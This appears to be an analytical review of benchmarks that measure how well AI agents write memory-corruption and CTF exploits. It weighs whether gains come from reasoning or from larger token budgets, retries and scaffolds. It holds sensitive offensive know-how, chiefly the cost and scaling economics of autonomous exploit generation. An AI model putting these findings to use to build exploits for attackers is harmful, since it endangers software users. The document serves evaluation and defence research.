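
Changing the scaffold had a similar effect to coaching. In Codex, which manages long histories for the model, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 bugs at about a fifth of the cost. It also completed the one exploit it had nearly finished before. On the benchmark's public scoreboard, Cheng and colleagues credit GPT-5.5 with two complete exploits, still far short of Mythos Preview.

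The repeated attempts also allow a rough check on whether some abilities were missing. Opus 4.7 made three uncoached attempts on each of 41 bugs and never got outside the sandbox. If it had a 3% chance on every attempt, it would have failed all 123 times only about 2% of the time, so its average chance was probably below 3%. An ability that succeeds 1% of the time is not strictly missing, but at that rate 30 attempts on one bug would have a 26% chance of producing a success and would cost almost $900. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox in 41 of its 123 attempts, or one in three, at an average of $204 each.

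Mythos Preview's failures show a similar pattern. If all 41 bugs had been equally hard for it, a one-in-three chance of escaping the sandbox per attempt would have got it out on about 70% of them in three attempts, but it escaped on 51%. Its failures were concentrated on certain bugs, as one would expect if some exploits needed a step that it seldom or never found. Lee and Brumley write that the sandbox was no real barrier for Mythos Preview. They base this on the 21 bugs where it escaped, though it had built primitives inside the sandbox on 35.

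Cheng and colleagues report that extra attempts still helped Mythos Preview. Combining the coached and uncoached versions doubled the attempts to six per bug and raised its complete exploits from 18 to 21. The two versions used different prompts, so the gain could come from the variety of prompts as well as the number of attempts. Lee and Brumley made five attempts per bug with the Claude models but used only three in their main results, so it is unclear how much the other two would have added.

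### Newer models on the same benchmark

Lee and Brumley expected public models to close the gap, and by the scores that companies report, they have. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym, Astra solved 42.4% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, and Astra used substantially fewer output tokens. The improvement therefore didn't come from writing more, which suggests greater ability rather than more search. This doesn't show that better reasoning was the cause, because a new model may also know more about exploitation.

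OpenAI says models may have already seen information about older vulnerabilities, so it built a second test from V8-style exploit tasks based on bugs from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5%. The newer bugs may be harder, and the two tests may not measure exactly the same thing, but such a large drop from the original test suggests that some of the success on its 41 bugs came from prior knowledge rather than from working out the exploit. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any reasoning-effort setting, so its results don't show how much the extra reasoning contributed.

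### Token use across ten agents

If search alone explained success, agents that used more tokens would tend to do better. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten CTF challenges, with three attempts each and a limit of 60 steps. They divided every challenge into checkpoints taken from published solutions, so an agent earned partial credit for progress such as getting a first foothold on the target. One language model summarised each log and another decided which checkpoints the agent had reached. The automatic scores agreed with human raters' scores almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

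GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing 35% of the checkpoints with an average of 31.9 million tokens per challenge. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million and completed 20%, and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used 46.4 million and completed 13%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that success depends less on how much an agent interacts than on how well it reasons and which actions it chooses. They also found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, some repeating commands that had already failed and others starting over.

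Their results don't show that tokens are unimportant. The three models that used the fewest tokens also scored lowest, and the cheap models in the test were far from the strongest available. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 57 of its 60 steps, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. The challenges are also a poor match for binary exploitation, since they mostly involve breaking into web applications and then gaining higher privileges, and none depends on memory corruption. Above all, comparing ten models at the same step limit can't show what any one of them would do with twice as many steps.

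## The case that longer search produces the gains

An agent can usually tell whether an exploit works by running it. It can therefore keep testing exploits and using the results to revise them until one works or its token budget runs out. On this view, solve rates rose largely because evaluators let agents run longer, and some models that failed with 2 million tokens could already have succeeded with 50 million.

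### Why exploitation suits search

Security researcher Sean Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gives two conditions under which a group can get results simply by using more tokens. First, the agent must be able to search without human help, which requires a working environment, suitable tools and a model good enough to explore new parts of the search space when given more tokens. Second, the agent must have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check its answer. Exploit development meets both conditions. In Heelan's tests, the checking software looked for an effect that the target program can't normally produce, such as opening a network connection.

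An attacker can also do the whole search offline, on a private copy of the program, so a failed guess wastes only tokens. But when an attacker is moving through a live network, one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attack.

Evidence from other fields suggests that extra tries help more when answers can be checked automatically. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites AlphaCode, an early code-writing system that solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR also cites a study in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of tries grew ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, though, methods for picking out the correct answer stopped improving after several hundred tries.

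McFadyen and colleagues measured more directly how much a check helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it didn't. The difference was much smaller on coding tasks, perhaps because an agent can run its code to see whether it works. An agent writing an exploit can similarly run it to test it.

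Some defences may become less useful if agents can test guesses with little effort. Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, argues that mitigations that mainly make the work tedious no longer help, because an agent can improve an exploit step by step. Results from ExploitGym only partly fit this argument, because Claude Mythos Preview lost most of its successes on ordinary programs once the standard defences were on.

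### Heelan's experiment

Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a memory-corruption bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his agents had found the bug, and no public exploit for it existed, so the models couldn't have memorised a solution. He set six scenarios with different mitigations, constraints and goals, such as starting a shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

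Each agent had ten runs, each limited to 30 million tokens, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Both agents used source code reading, debugging, and trial and error to turn the bug into a primitive for reading and changing the program's memory.

The hardest scenario combined several mitigations with a version of QuickJS with its built-in file functions removed. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he puts the true cost at about $150. He hadn't seen the approach it used written down anywhere, though he suspects some professionals know it.

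From these results, Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a group can use over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit how many exploits it can produce. He could solve harder scenarios by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models.

The experiment is good evidence that modest token caps can cause a test to miss exploits, since a run stopped at 30 million tokens would have missed the hardest one. It is weaker evidence about how success grows with budget, because Heelan did not run the same scenario at a series of budgets. His token counts also include input, so a 50-million-token run contains far fewer than 50 million tokens of new reasoning.

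Heelan notes that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and he wondered how agents would do on Chrome's V8. *ExploitBench* partly answers this. GPT-5.5, a newer model than either of his, almost never escaped V8's sandbox, although its average attempt cost about as much as the hardest QuickJS run. Either V8 needs far larger budgets or the model lacked the baseline ability that Heelan's first condition requires. He suggests a test that could help settle such questions, in which developers would spend billions of tokens on targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, then publish the amount spent and the number of exploits, even if it were zero.

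### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular compared budgets in a study published in March 2026. Each ran a selection of its own private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar.

Success rates kept rising at these budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular conclude that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less.

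AISI's later *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a change in the length of task that a model can handle. One recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans about 40 minutes when it was given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about four hours when it was given 50 million. The model's measured ability therefore depends heavily on the token cap.

### What each doubling adds

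AISI found that its success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If S₀ is the success rate at a starting budget B₀, and each doubling adds g points, the success rate at a budget B is

S(B) = S₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. The table applies that rate to other budgets. Its last column divides each budget by the success rate to give the tokens per success if every run used its whole budget.

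| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21.2% | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |
| 100 million | 35.4% | 283 million |

Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens. Going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, and so does going from 50 million to 100 million. This model would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach a 50% success rate. At the price Heelan paid for Opus 4.5, about a dollar per million tokens, that is roughly $650 per attempt. So on hard tasks, a model may fall well short of reliable success on any realistic budget, even if each doubling keeps adding the same gain.

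The rule also can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. METR treats log-linear growth as a common pattern in this kind of data and notes that some tasks may show no consistent relationship.

### What produces the logarithmic curve

Repeated guessing on a single task would not produce this curve. If every 2 million tokens gave the model an independent 5% chance of success, it would have 25 chances in 50 million tokens and succeed about 72% of the time, far more than the 30% in AISI's illustration. A logarithmic curve therefore implies that either later tokens are less productive than earlier ones or the tasks vary greatly in how many tokens they need.

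AISI found evidence of this variation by comparing the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled human would need, using its own CTF tasks and METR's software tasks. Tokens rose almost in proportion to human time, so an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. If a test contains tasks of many different lengths, each doubling of the token budget lets the agent solve more of them. For example, if ten tasks needed 1, 2, 4, 8 million tokens and so on, each doubling would add exactly one solve.

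AISI infers from the runs that used the fewest tokens that the work itself requires a minimum number, which weakens the case for search in one respect. An agent on a long task may need 40 million tokens because the exploit has many steps, even if it plans well and rarely guesses wrong. The rising curves show that agents need large token budgets, but not how much of those budgets goes to trial and error.

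### Why cost per success falls and then rises

The last column of the table also shows why cost per success has a low point. Doubling the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens slightly more than doubles the success rate, so each success costs a little less. Doubling it again raises the success rate by only about half, so each success costs more. In this illustration, cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model would fail more than 90% of the time. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be far too small to show what a model can do.

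The table overstates the rise in cost per success, because a successful run stops as soon as it has the flag. But AISI and Irregular plotted cost per success for subsets of their difficult challenges and found the same fall and rise. The low point tends to come at a larger token budget on hard tasks, since a task that needs 30 million tokens yields no successes at 3 million.

Each run was fairly cheap. AISI's averaged about $10 with the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to as much as $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The expense comes from repeating them. Five attempts at each of the 71 challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' CTF set would cost about $3,500 per model at AISI's average.

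Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports two cases from other kinds of hacking. A model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. It solved a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known bug in about 4% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved, because many attackers can afford those sums and keep retrying.

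The network challenge also limits the case for longer runs, because the agent benefited from having many attempts and the length of each seems to have added little. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, less than a fifth of the average for all runs. The few successes mostly came early, and most of the money went on failures that continued towards the 1,000-iteration limit.

### Offence and defence on a small budget

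*Beyond Success Rate* tested whether extra compute helps offence more than defence. It measured offence on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each and a cap of $2.10 per attempt. It measured defence on 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an analyst searches security logs to reconstruct two attacks. The researchers then rescored the finished runs, counting any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. They hadn't told the agents about the cost limit, which makes the rescoring more trustworthy.

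| Model | Offence, $0.80 cap | Offence, $2.10 cap | Defence, $0.80 cap | Defence, $2.10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained far more on offence than on defence. In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek's defence cap to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on offence (2.6), though it had little left to gain on offence.

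DeepSeek v4 Flash is the best example in these results of search making up for weaker judgment. It averaged 145 tool calls per attempt on Cybench, against 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving challenges after more than 800 calls, while most models stopped improving by about 50. It scored within eight points of GPT-5.5 and cost only slightly more in total.

DeepSeek's extra successes each cost much more than its first ones. With the $0.80 cap, it succeeded in about 89 of its 117 attempts for $30.43, or roughly $0.34 per success. The larger cap added about 12 successes for another $18.45, or about $1.54 each, though these sums are still trivial for an attacker.

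The comparison with defence is imperfect. On questions with hints, each wrong answer revealed the next hint and reduced the points available, so repeated guessing lowered the score. The models also knew much of the material already. With no tools and no logs, GPT-5.5 got 55% of the defence points and Opus 4.8 got 50%, which left less room for extra compute to raise the score. For offence, Cybench includes only two pwn tasks, and its solutions have been public for years. The study therefore supports a general claim about hacking challenges much better than a claim about memory corruption.

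### Where larger budgets added little

The AISI and Irregular study has a similar weakness, because both organisations used mixed cyber tasks and published no separate curve for binary exploitation. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates. If its 8% applied to a set of 71 tasks, it would be about six tasks, and if none of those was a pwn challenge, we would learn nothing about pwn from the figure. Heelan's experiment is about memory corruption but covers only one bug.

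AISI also can't say precisely how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. An agent without compaction can't make good use of 50 million tokens, so better compaction could be mistaken for a greater benefit from extra compute. AISI compared several models on the same type of scaffold, which shows that the model matters but doesn't measure how much the scaffold contributed.

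Other tests found little or no gain from more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several governments' AI institutes tested two openly released models on InterCode-CTF and Cybench tasks. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. One model tended to give up early, and the other used more of its tokens but often repeated the same plan.

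In the same exercise, the researchers tested whether more varied guesses would help by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. One model issued 142% more distinct commands, but its average score fell by 39%. Extra variety doesn't help when the model can't tell a promising result from a useless one, which is why Heelan's baseline condition matters. The test environment may explain part of the weak result, since signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of failed cases for one model and 40% for the other. Seah and colleagues also warn that stronger models might benefit from larger limits.

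McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus outside security. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on average. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added 0.3 points. By contrast, all ten models they tested on 71 CTF challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, to count as still improving, a model only had to gain the equivalent of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between half the cap and the cap. AISI's illustration implies about 18 points per tenfold increase, so a model could pass this test even if extra budget had almost stopped helping.

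Comparing how many tokens agents used can also mislead, because agents that are stuck keep using tokens until they reach a limit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their agents used an average of about 41 million tokens on one challenge and completed only 10% of it. Since heavy token use is often a sign of difficulty, their finding that tokens don't predict success is weak evidence against search. For the same reason, the strongest evidence for search comes from following the same runs across different budgets.

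Some tasks that once needed large token budgets no longer do. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take a skilled human up to 12 hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

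## The case that extra compute pays off mainly in stronger models

A stronger model can need fewer tokens for an old task and still gain more from extra tokens on a harder one. On this third view, a model's ability and its compute budget each make the other more useful. Extra tokens do little for a model that can't find the next stage of an exploit, and even a capable model can't finish one if it runs out of tokens halfway. It is therefore partly misleading to ask whether reasoning or longer search raised solve rates.

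In an invented example, an older model could eventually solve 30% of a set of tasks and a newer one 80%. A small budget lets either model finish a quarter of the tasks it could eventually solve, and a large budget lets it finish three quarters.

| | Small budget | Large budget | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 7.5% | 22.5% | 15 points |
| Newer model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
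| Gain from the newer model | 12.5 points | 37.5 points | |

Changing both the model and the budget raises the solve rate by 52.5 points. An evaluator who changes the model first will credit 12.5 of those points to the model and 40 to the budget, while one who raises the budget first will credit 15 to the budget and 37.5 to the model, and both are correct for their starting points. If the two effects were additive, the larger budget would add the same number of points for each model, and the order wouldn't matter. If the view is right, evaluators should find that the gain from a larger budget grows with the strength of the model.

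### Ten models on 71 hacking challenges

McFadyen and colleagues report CTF results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 challenges, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI had collected the data for earlier studies, using compaction and telling the agent whether it had solved the task.

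To write the cumulative success curve as a formula, let κᵢ be the number of tokens that attempt i had used when it first succeeded:

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if attempt i succeeded and κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Its slope at the cap is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, converted into a gain per tenfold increase:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

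For example, if a model succeeds in 200 of 355 attempts within 25 million tokens and in 213 within 50 million, its success rate rises from 56.3% to 60.0%. Dividing the 3.7-point gain by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, gives a slope of roughly 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

At the 50-million-token cap, all ten models' success rates were still rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is low, because a model meets it if just two of its 355 attempts first succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The result shows that no model had completely stopped gaining from more tokens, but not whether newer models gained more than older ones from the last 25 million.

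A second measure tests the prediction more directly. McFadyen and colleagues calculated each curve's average slope from the budget where success first passed 5% to the point where the curve flattened or reached the cap. Across ten models on the CTF challenges, the rank correlation between release date and this slope was 0.944, where 1 would mean that a newer model always had a steeper curve. The same correlation was 0.6 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam.

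Part of this is arithmetic, however. If two models start succeeding at about the same budget, the one that ends higher must have the steeper average slope, and the correlation between release date and final CTF score was also 0.944. Final score and slope don't always rise together, since newer models ended higher on Humanity's Last Exam without steeper slopes. But a curve that rises quickly over the first few million tokens and then barely moves will also have a steep average, so a better test would compare how many points each model gained over the same range, say from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular's earlier comparison, in which older models gained less from larger budgets, is consistent with this view.

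Results from simulated network attacks suggest a more complicated pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, recent models "disproportionately benefit from higher token limits". In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at the 100-million-token cap. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps. Extra compute may therefore help most when a model is strong enough to start a task but not yet strong enough to finish it with few tokens.

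These curves are only indirect evidence about binary exploitation. McFadyen and colleagues say the 71 challenges cover areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, but not how many, if any, involve memory corruption.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A score can rise because a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five attempts. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on the tasks it has reached, and reliability is how often it succeeds on them.

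For each measure, they fitted a regression on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. They scaled the dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each date coefficient estimates the change over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview on a task of average difficulty.

| Measure | CTF coefficient | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | The newest model reaches about 49 points more of the tasks |
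| Efficiency | −0.599 (on a log₁₀ scale) | It needs about a quarter as many output tokens |
| Reliability | +0.218 | It succeeds about 22 points more often on tasks it has reached |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all their benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. The CTF challenges fit that conclusion less well than the other sets because they also show the largest gain in efficiency. That gain is smaller, but still present, on the 27 tasks that all ten models reached, where the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest.

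When a model can already solve a task, needing fewer tokens has much the same effect as having a bigger token budget. That helps explain how models can improve quickly even when the budget stays fixed. AISI estimated in February 2026 that, with a constant limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber task a model could handle 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The limit still constrained GPT-5.5 on one of the six longest tasks, which it solved every time once AISI removed the limit.

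Reach and reliability improved mostly on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measure difficulty by the median model's solve rate. According to their coefficients, the newest model is about 68 percentage points more likely than the oldest to reach a task with a solve rate 25 points below average, and about 30 points more likely to reach one 25 points above average. Its reliability is about 46 points higher than the oldest model's on the harder task and roughly the same on the easier one.

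This is partly a ceiling effect. All ten models, including o3, could already solve 27 of the 71 tasks (38%), and the typical model solved them almost every time. Newer models could hardly improve on those tasks, so the gains had to come from the other 44. Compute also matters, because harder tasks tend to need more tokens. A 50-million-token budget is therefore useful to a model that can solve them, while a model that can't will waste most of it.

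The three-part split does not fully separate reach from reliability. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five, so it will usually count as not having reached the task. If its success rate rises to 60%, that chance becomes 91%. Some of the measured gain in reach may therefore come from models becoming more reliable at tasks that older ones could already solve occasionally.

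### Two hours and six hours on real bugs

CTF sets are also becoming too easy to show which of the best models is stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that this was hard to see on benchmarks where scores were already close to the maximum. ExploitGym leaves much more room for scores to rise.

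Wang and colleagues took 520 of the benchmark's 898 bugs from 161 open-source projects written mostly in C and C++, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Most of the bugs from the open-source projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software automatically. OSS-Fuzz builds include checks that halt a program at the first memory error, which would block any exploit, so the researchers rebuilt every target without them. They withheld the patch and cut off general web access so that agents couldn't look up published exploits. An agent can read the flag only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have.

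The table gives successes within the two-hour limit, with standard defences off. The last column is the average cost per task times 898, divided by the number of successes. Wang and colleagues estimated the costs but gave none for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | – | – |
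| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

Ordinary programs are the closest match to traditional pwn challenges. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the bugs in these programs, and GPT-5.5 exploited 14%. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but the three strongest models exploited nearly the same share of V8 bugs as of bugs in ordinary programs. The kernel was harder for all three, and GPT-5.5 did better there than Mythos Preview.

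Models with similar costs per task produced very different numbers of exploits. Opus 4.6 cost almost as much per task as GPT-5.4 but produced fewer than a third as many exploits. GPT-5.5 cost about a third more than GPT-5.4 but produced more than twice as many. Opus 4.7 had the cheapest runs because it often gave up early, so its cost per success makes it look more capable than it is.

Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing afterwards. Mythos Preview gained exploits quickly for the first hour and was still adding them well past the second, with no clear plateau. Opus 4.6 had kept working even when it was no longer succeeding. In the two-hour runs, its successful exploits took 18 minutes on average, but its average task lasted 67 minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest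 that it could solve only a narrow set of straightforward tasks and lacked the sustained reasoning needed for the rest.

This is the clearest case of the pattern that the third view predicts, because the extra four hours helped Mythos Preview a lot and Opus 4.6 hardly at all. The seven models together solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs, and 239 when the six-hour runs are included. Since Opus 4.6 barely improved, Mythos Preview must account for nearly all of the 49 additional tasks. If the long runs started afresh, some of those probably came from having a second attempt rather than more time.

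The comparison has other weaknesses. It involves only two models, one of which also had an extra file of instructions, and a limit on clock time favours a model that generates text faster.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) adds newer figures but doesn't settle the comparison. Under the two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 solved 15.1% of ExploitGym tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9%. With six hours, Sol solved 33.7%. The newer model therefore added 9.8 points, and four more hours added another 8.8. OpenAI gives no six-hour result for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell whether the older model would gain less from the extra time. OpenAI also ran the tests on an internal service that generates text faster than its public one, so its two hours allowed more work than an outside evaluator's would. That may be why its score for GPT-5.5 is higher than the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. In September, OpenAI's announcement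 of GPT-6 Astra reported 30.3% for Sol, which falls between the company's two earlier figures for that model.

### Weaker models with more help

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several agents for hours and helped weaker models, which suggests that extra compute can pay off for them too. It splits exploitation into three stages: understanding the bug, finding primitives and building the full attack. At each stage, a planner proposes up to three routes, three agents test them in parallel, and a controller accepts progress only when the running program provides evidence of it. The agents share a record of verified facts and failed routes and receive expert advice for the current stage.

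Wang, Guo and colleagues tested it on ExploitGym with two openly released models from Zhipu and compared their results with public results for the same models running in Claude Code.

| Model | Claude Code | DoGNAVY-Exploit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 79 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 130 | 157 | 27 |

The weaker model gained more, the reverse of the predicted pattern. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that a scaffold added more solves for o1-preview than for GPT-4o on early pwn challenges. The results may differ because their scaffold mostly removed irrelevant code and left the planning to the model, whereas *DoGNAVY-Exploit* does some of the planning itself. That can partly make up for a weaker model's poorer planning.

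The results aren't directly comparable, though. The new system ran on only 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 485 with GLM-5.3, while the Claude Code results cover all 898. It might have solved more if it had tried the rest, and those tasks could change the size of either gain. It also had eight hours per task instead of six, and its parallel agents could use more tokens per hour. The expert advice adds knowledge as well as compute, so the gains can't be credited to longer search alone.

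A controlled test on Cybench is fairer. The new system solved 39 of 40 tasks, compared with 35 for the ordinary coding agent it was built on, when both used GLM-5.2 and had an eight-hour limit. It solved the last task when given ten hours. But only two Cybench tasks involve binary exploitation (pwn), and the ordinary agent's score left little room for improvement.

Even on ExploitGym, changing the model mattered more than changing the scaffold. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code added 91 exploits, more than twice what the new system added to either model. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* is good evidence that weaker models can use extra compute if someone organises it for them, but it doesn't overturn the finding that, in an ordinary agent, the strongest models gain the most from a long run.

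### What "stronger" includes

The ten models in the CTF suite and the models in the six-hour ExploitGym runs are all reasoning models. Neither test includes a non-reasoning model for comparison, so neither can show how much reasoning added. They show that a year of progress, which combined several changes, made models better at using compute.

Model size is one of them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes at the same time, and on ExploitBench the largest, Sol, scored 73.5%, the middle one, Terra, 52.9%, and the smallest, Luna, 33.2%. All three can reason, so reasoning training alone doesn't explain the 40-point gap between Sol and Luna. Size alone doesn't explain the scores either, because Terra beat the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, which scored 47.9%. OpenAI sells Terra at a lower price than GPT-5.5 and describes the two as roughly competitive in general performance.

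Training on security tasks could matter as much, and it may give models different strengths. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve 56 of the ExploitGym tasks within two hours, and GPT-5.5 was the only one to solve another 26. GPT-5.5's lead on kernel tasks would be hard to explain if the two models differed only in general reasoning ability. A model can also be trained further without a change of name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview a few weeks apart, and only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

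Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks at each step, didn't vary within any model in these comparisons. Wang and colleagues set it to the highest level wherever they could, except for Opus 4.7, which tended to stop early. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 after six hours could therefore come from better reasoning, more knowledge of exploitation, a larger model or a mixture of these. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires running one model at several effort settings on the same tasks.

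## Reasoning effort and repeated attempts tested on the same tasks

Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.6, 20 tasks from *CyberBinGym*, first with reasoning turned off and then with reasoning at maximum. In another test, also on 20 tasks, they recorded three independent attempts at each task.

### How CyberBinGym checks an exploit

The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects, including image decoders, network software and cryptography libraries. The median program has about 2,800 functions. Wijayadi and colleagues built the unpatched and patched versions of each program without function names, debugging information or built-in error checks, all of which would have helped the agent locate the bug. The agent also can't search the web for information about the bug.

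Each attempt gets two scores. For the trigger score, the agent submits an input, and the grader runs it on two hidden builds that report memory errors. The input must cause the expected error in the vulnerable build and none in the repaired one. For the exploit score, the agent must retrieve a random flag from the victim service, where the vulnerable program runs without permission to read the flag. The researchers then check the agent's log by hand and reject the flag if the agent reached it directly through the test environment or used a command feature that the program already had.

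An exploit counts even if it uses a different bug from the intended one, unlike in ExploitGym. In the main test of 100 tasks, Codex triggered the intended bug on 88 and produced 20 exploits, two of them on tasks where its trigger had failed the check. Each attempt was limited to 1,000 model calls. Codex averaged 286, so the limit can have cut short only a minority of attempts.

### Maximum reasoning against none

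| Codex with GPT-5.6, 20 tasks | Bugs triggered | Exploits | Cost per task | Time per task | Cost per triggered bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6 | 0 | $2.33 | 22 minutes | $8 |
| Maximum reasoning | 18 | 5 | $31.42 | 2 hours 25 minutes | $35 |

The gap in triggered bugs is too large to be luck, but the gap in exploits is less certain. On five tasks, only one setting produced an exploit, and it was maximum reasoning every time. If effort made no difference, each setting would be equally likely to be the successful one, and this result would occur about 3% of the time. With four such tasks instead of five, it would occur about 6% of the time.

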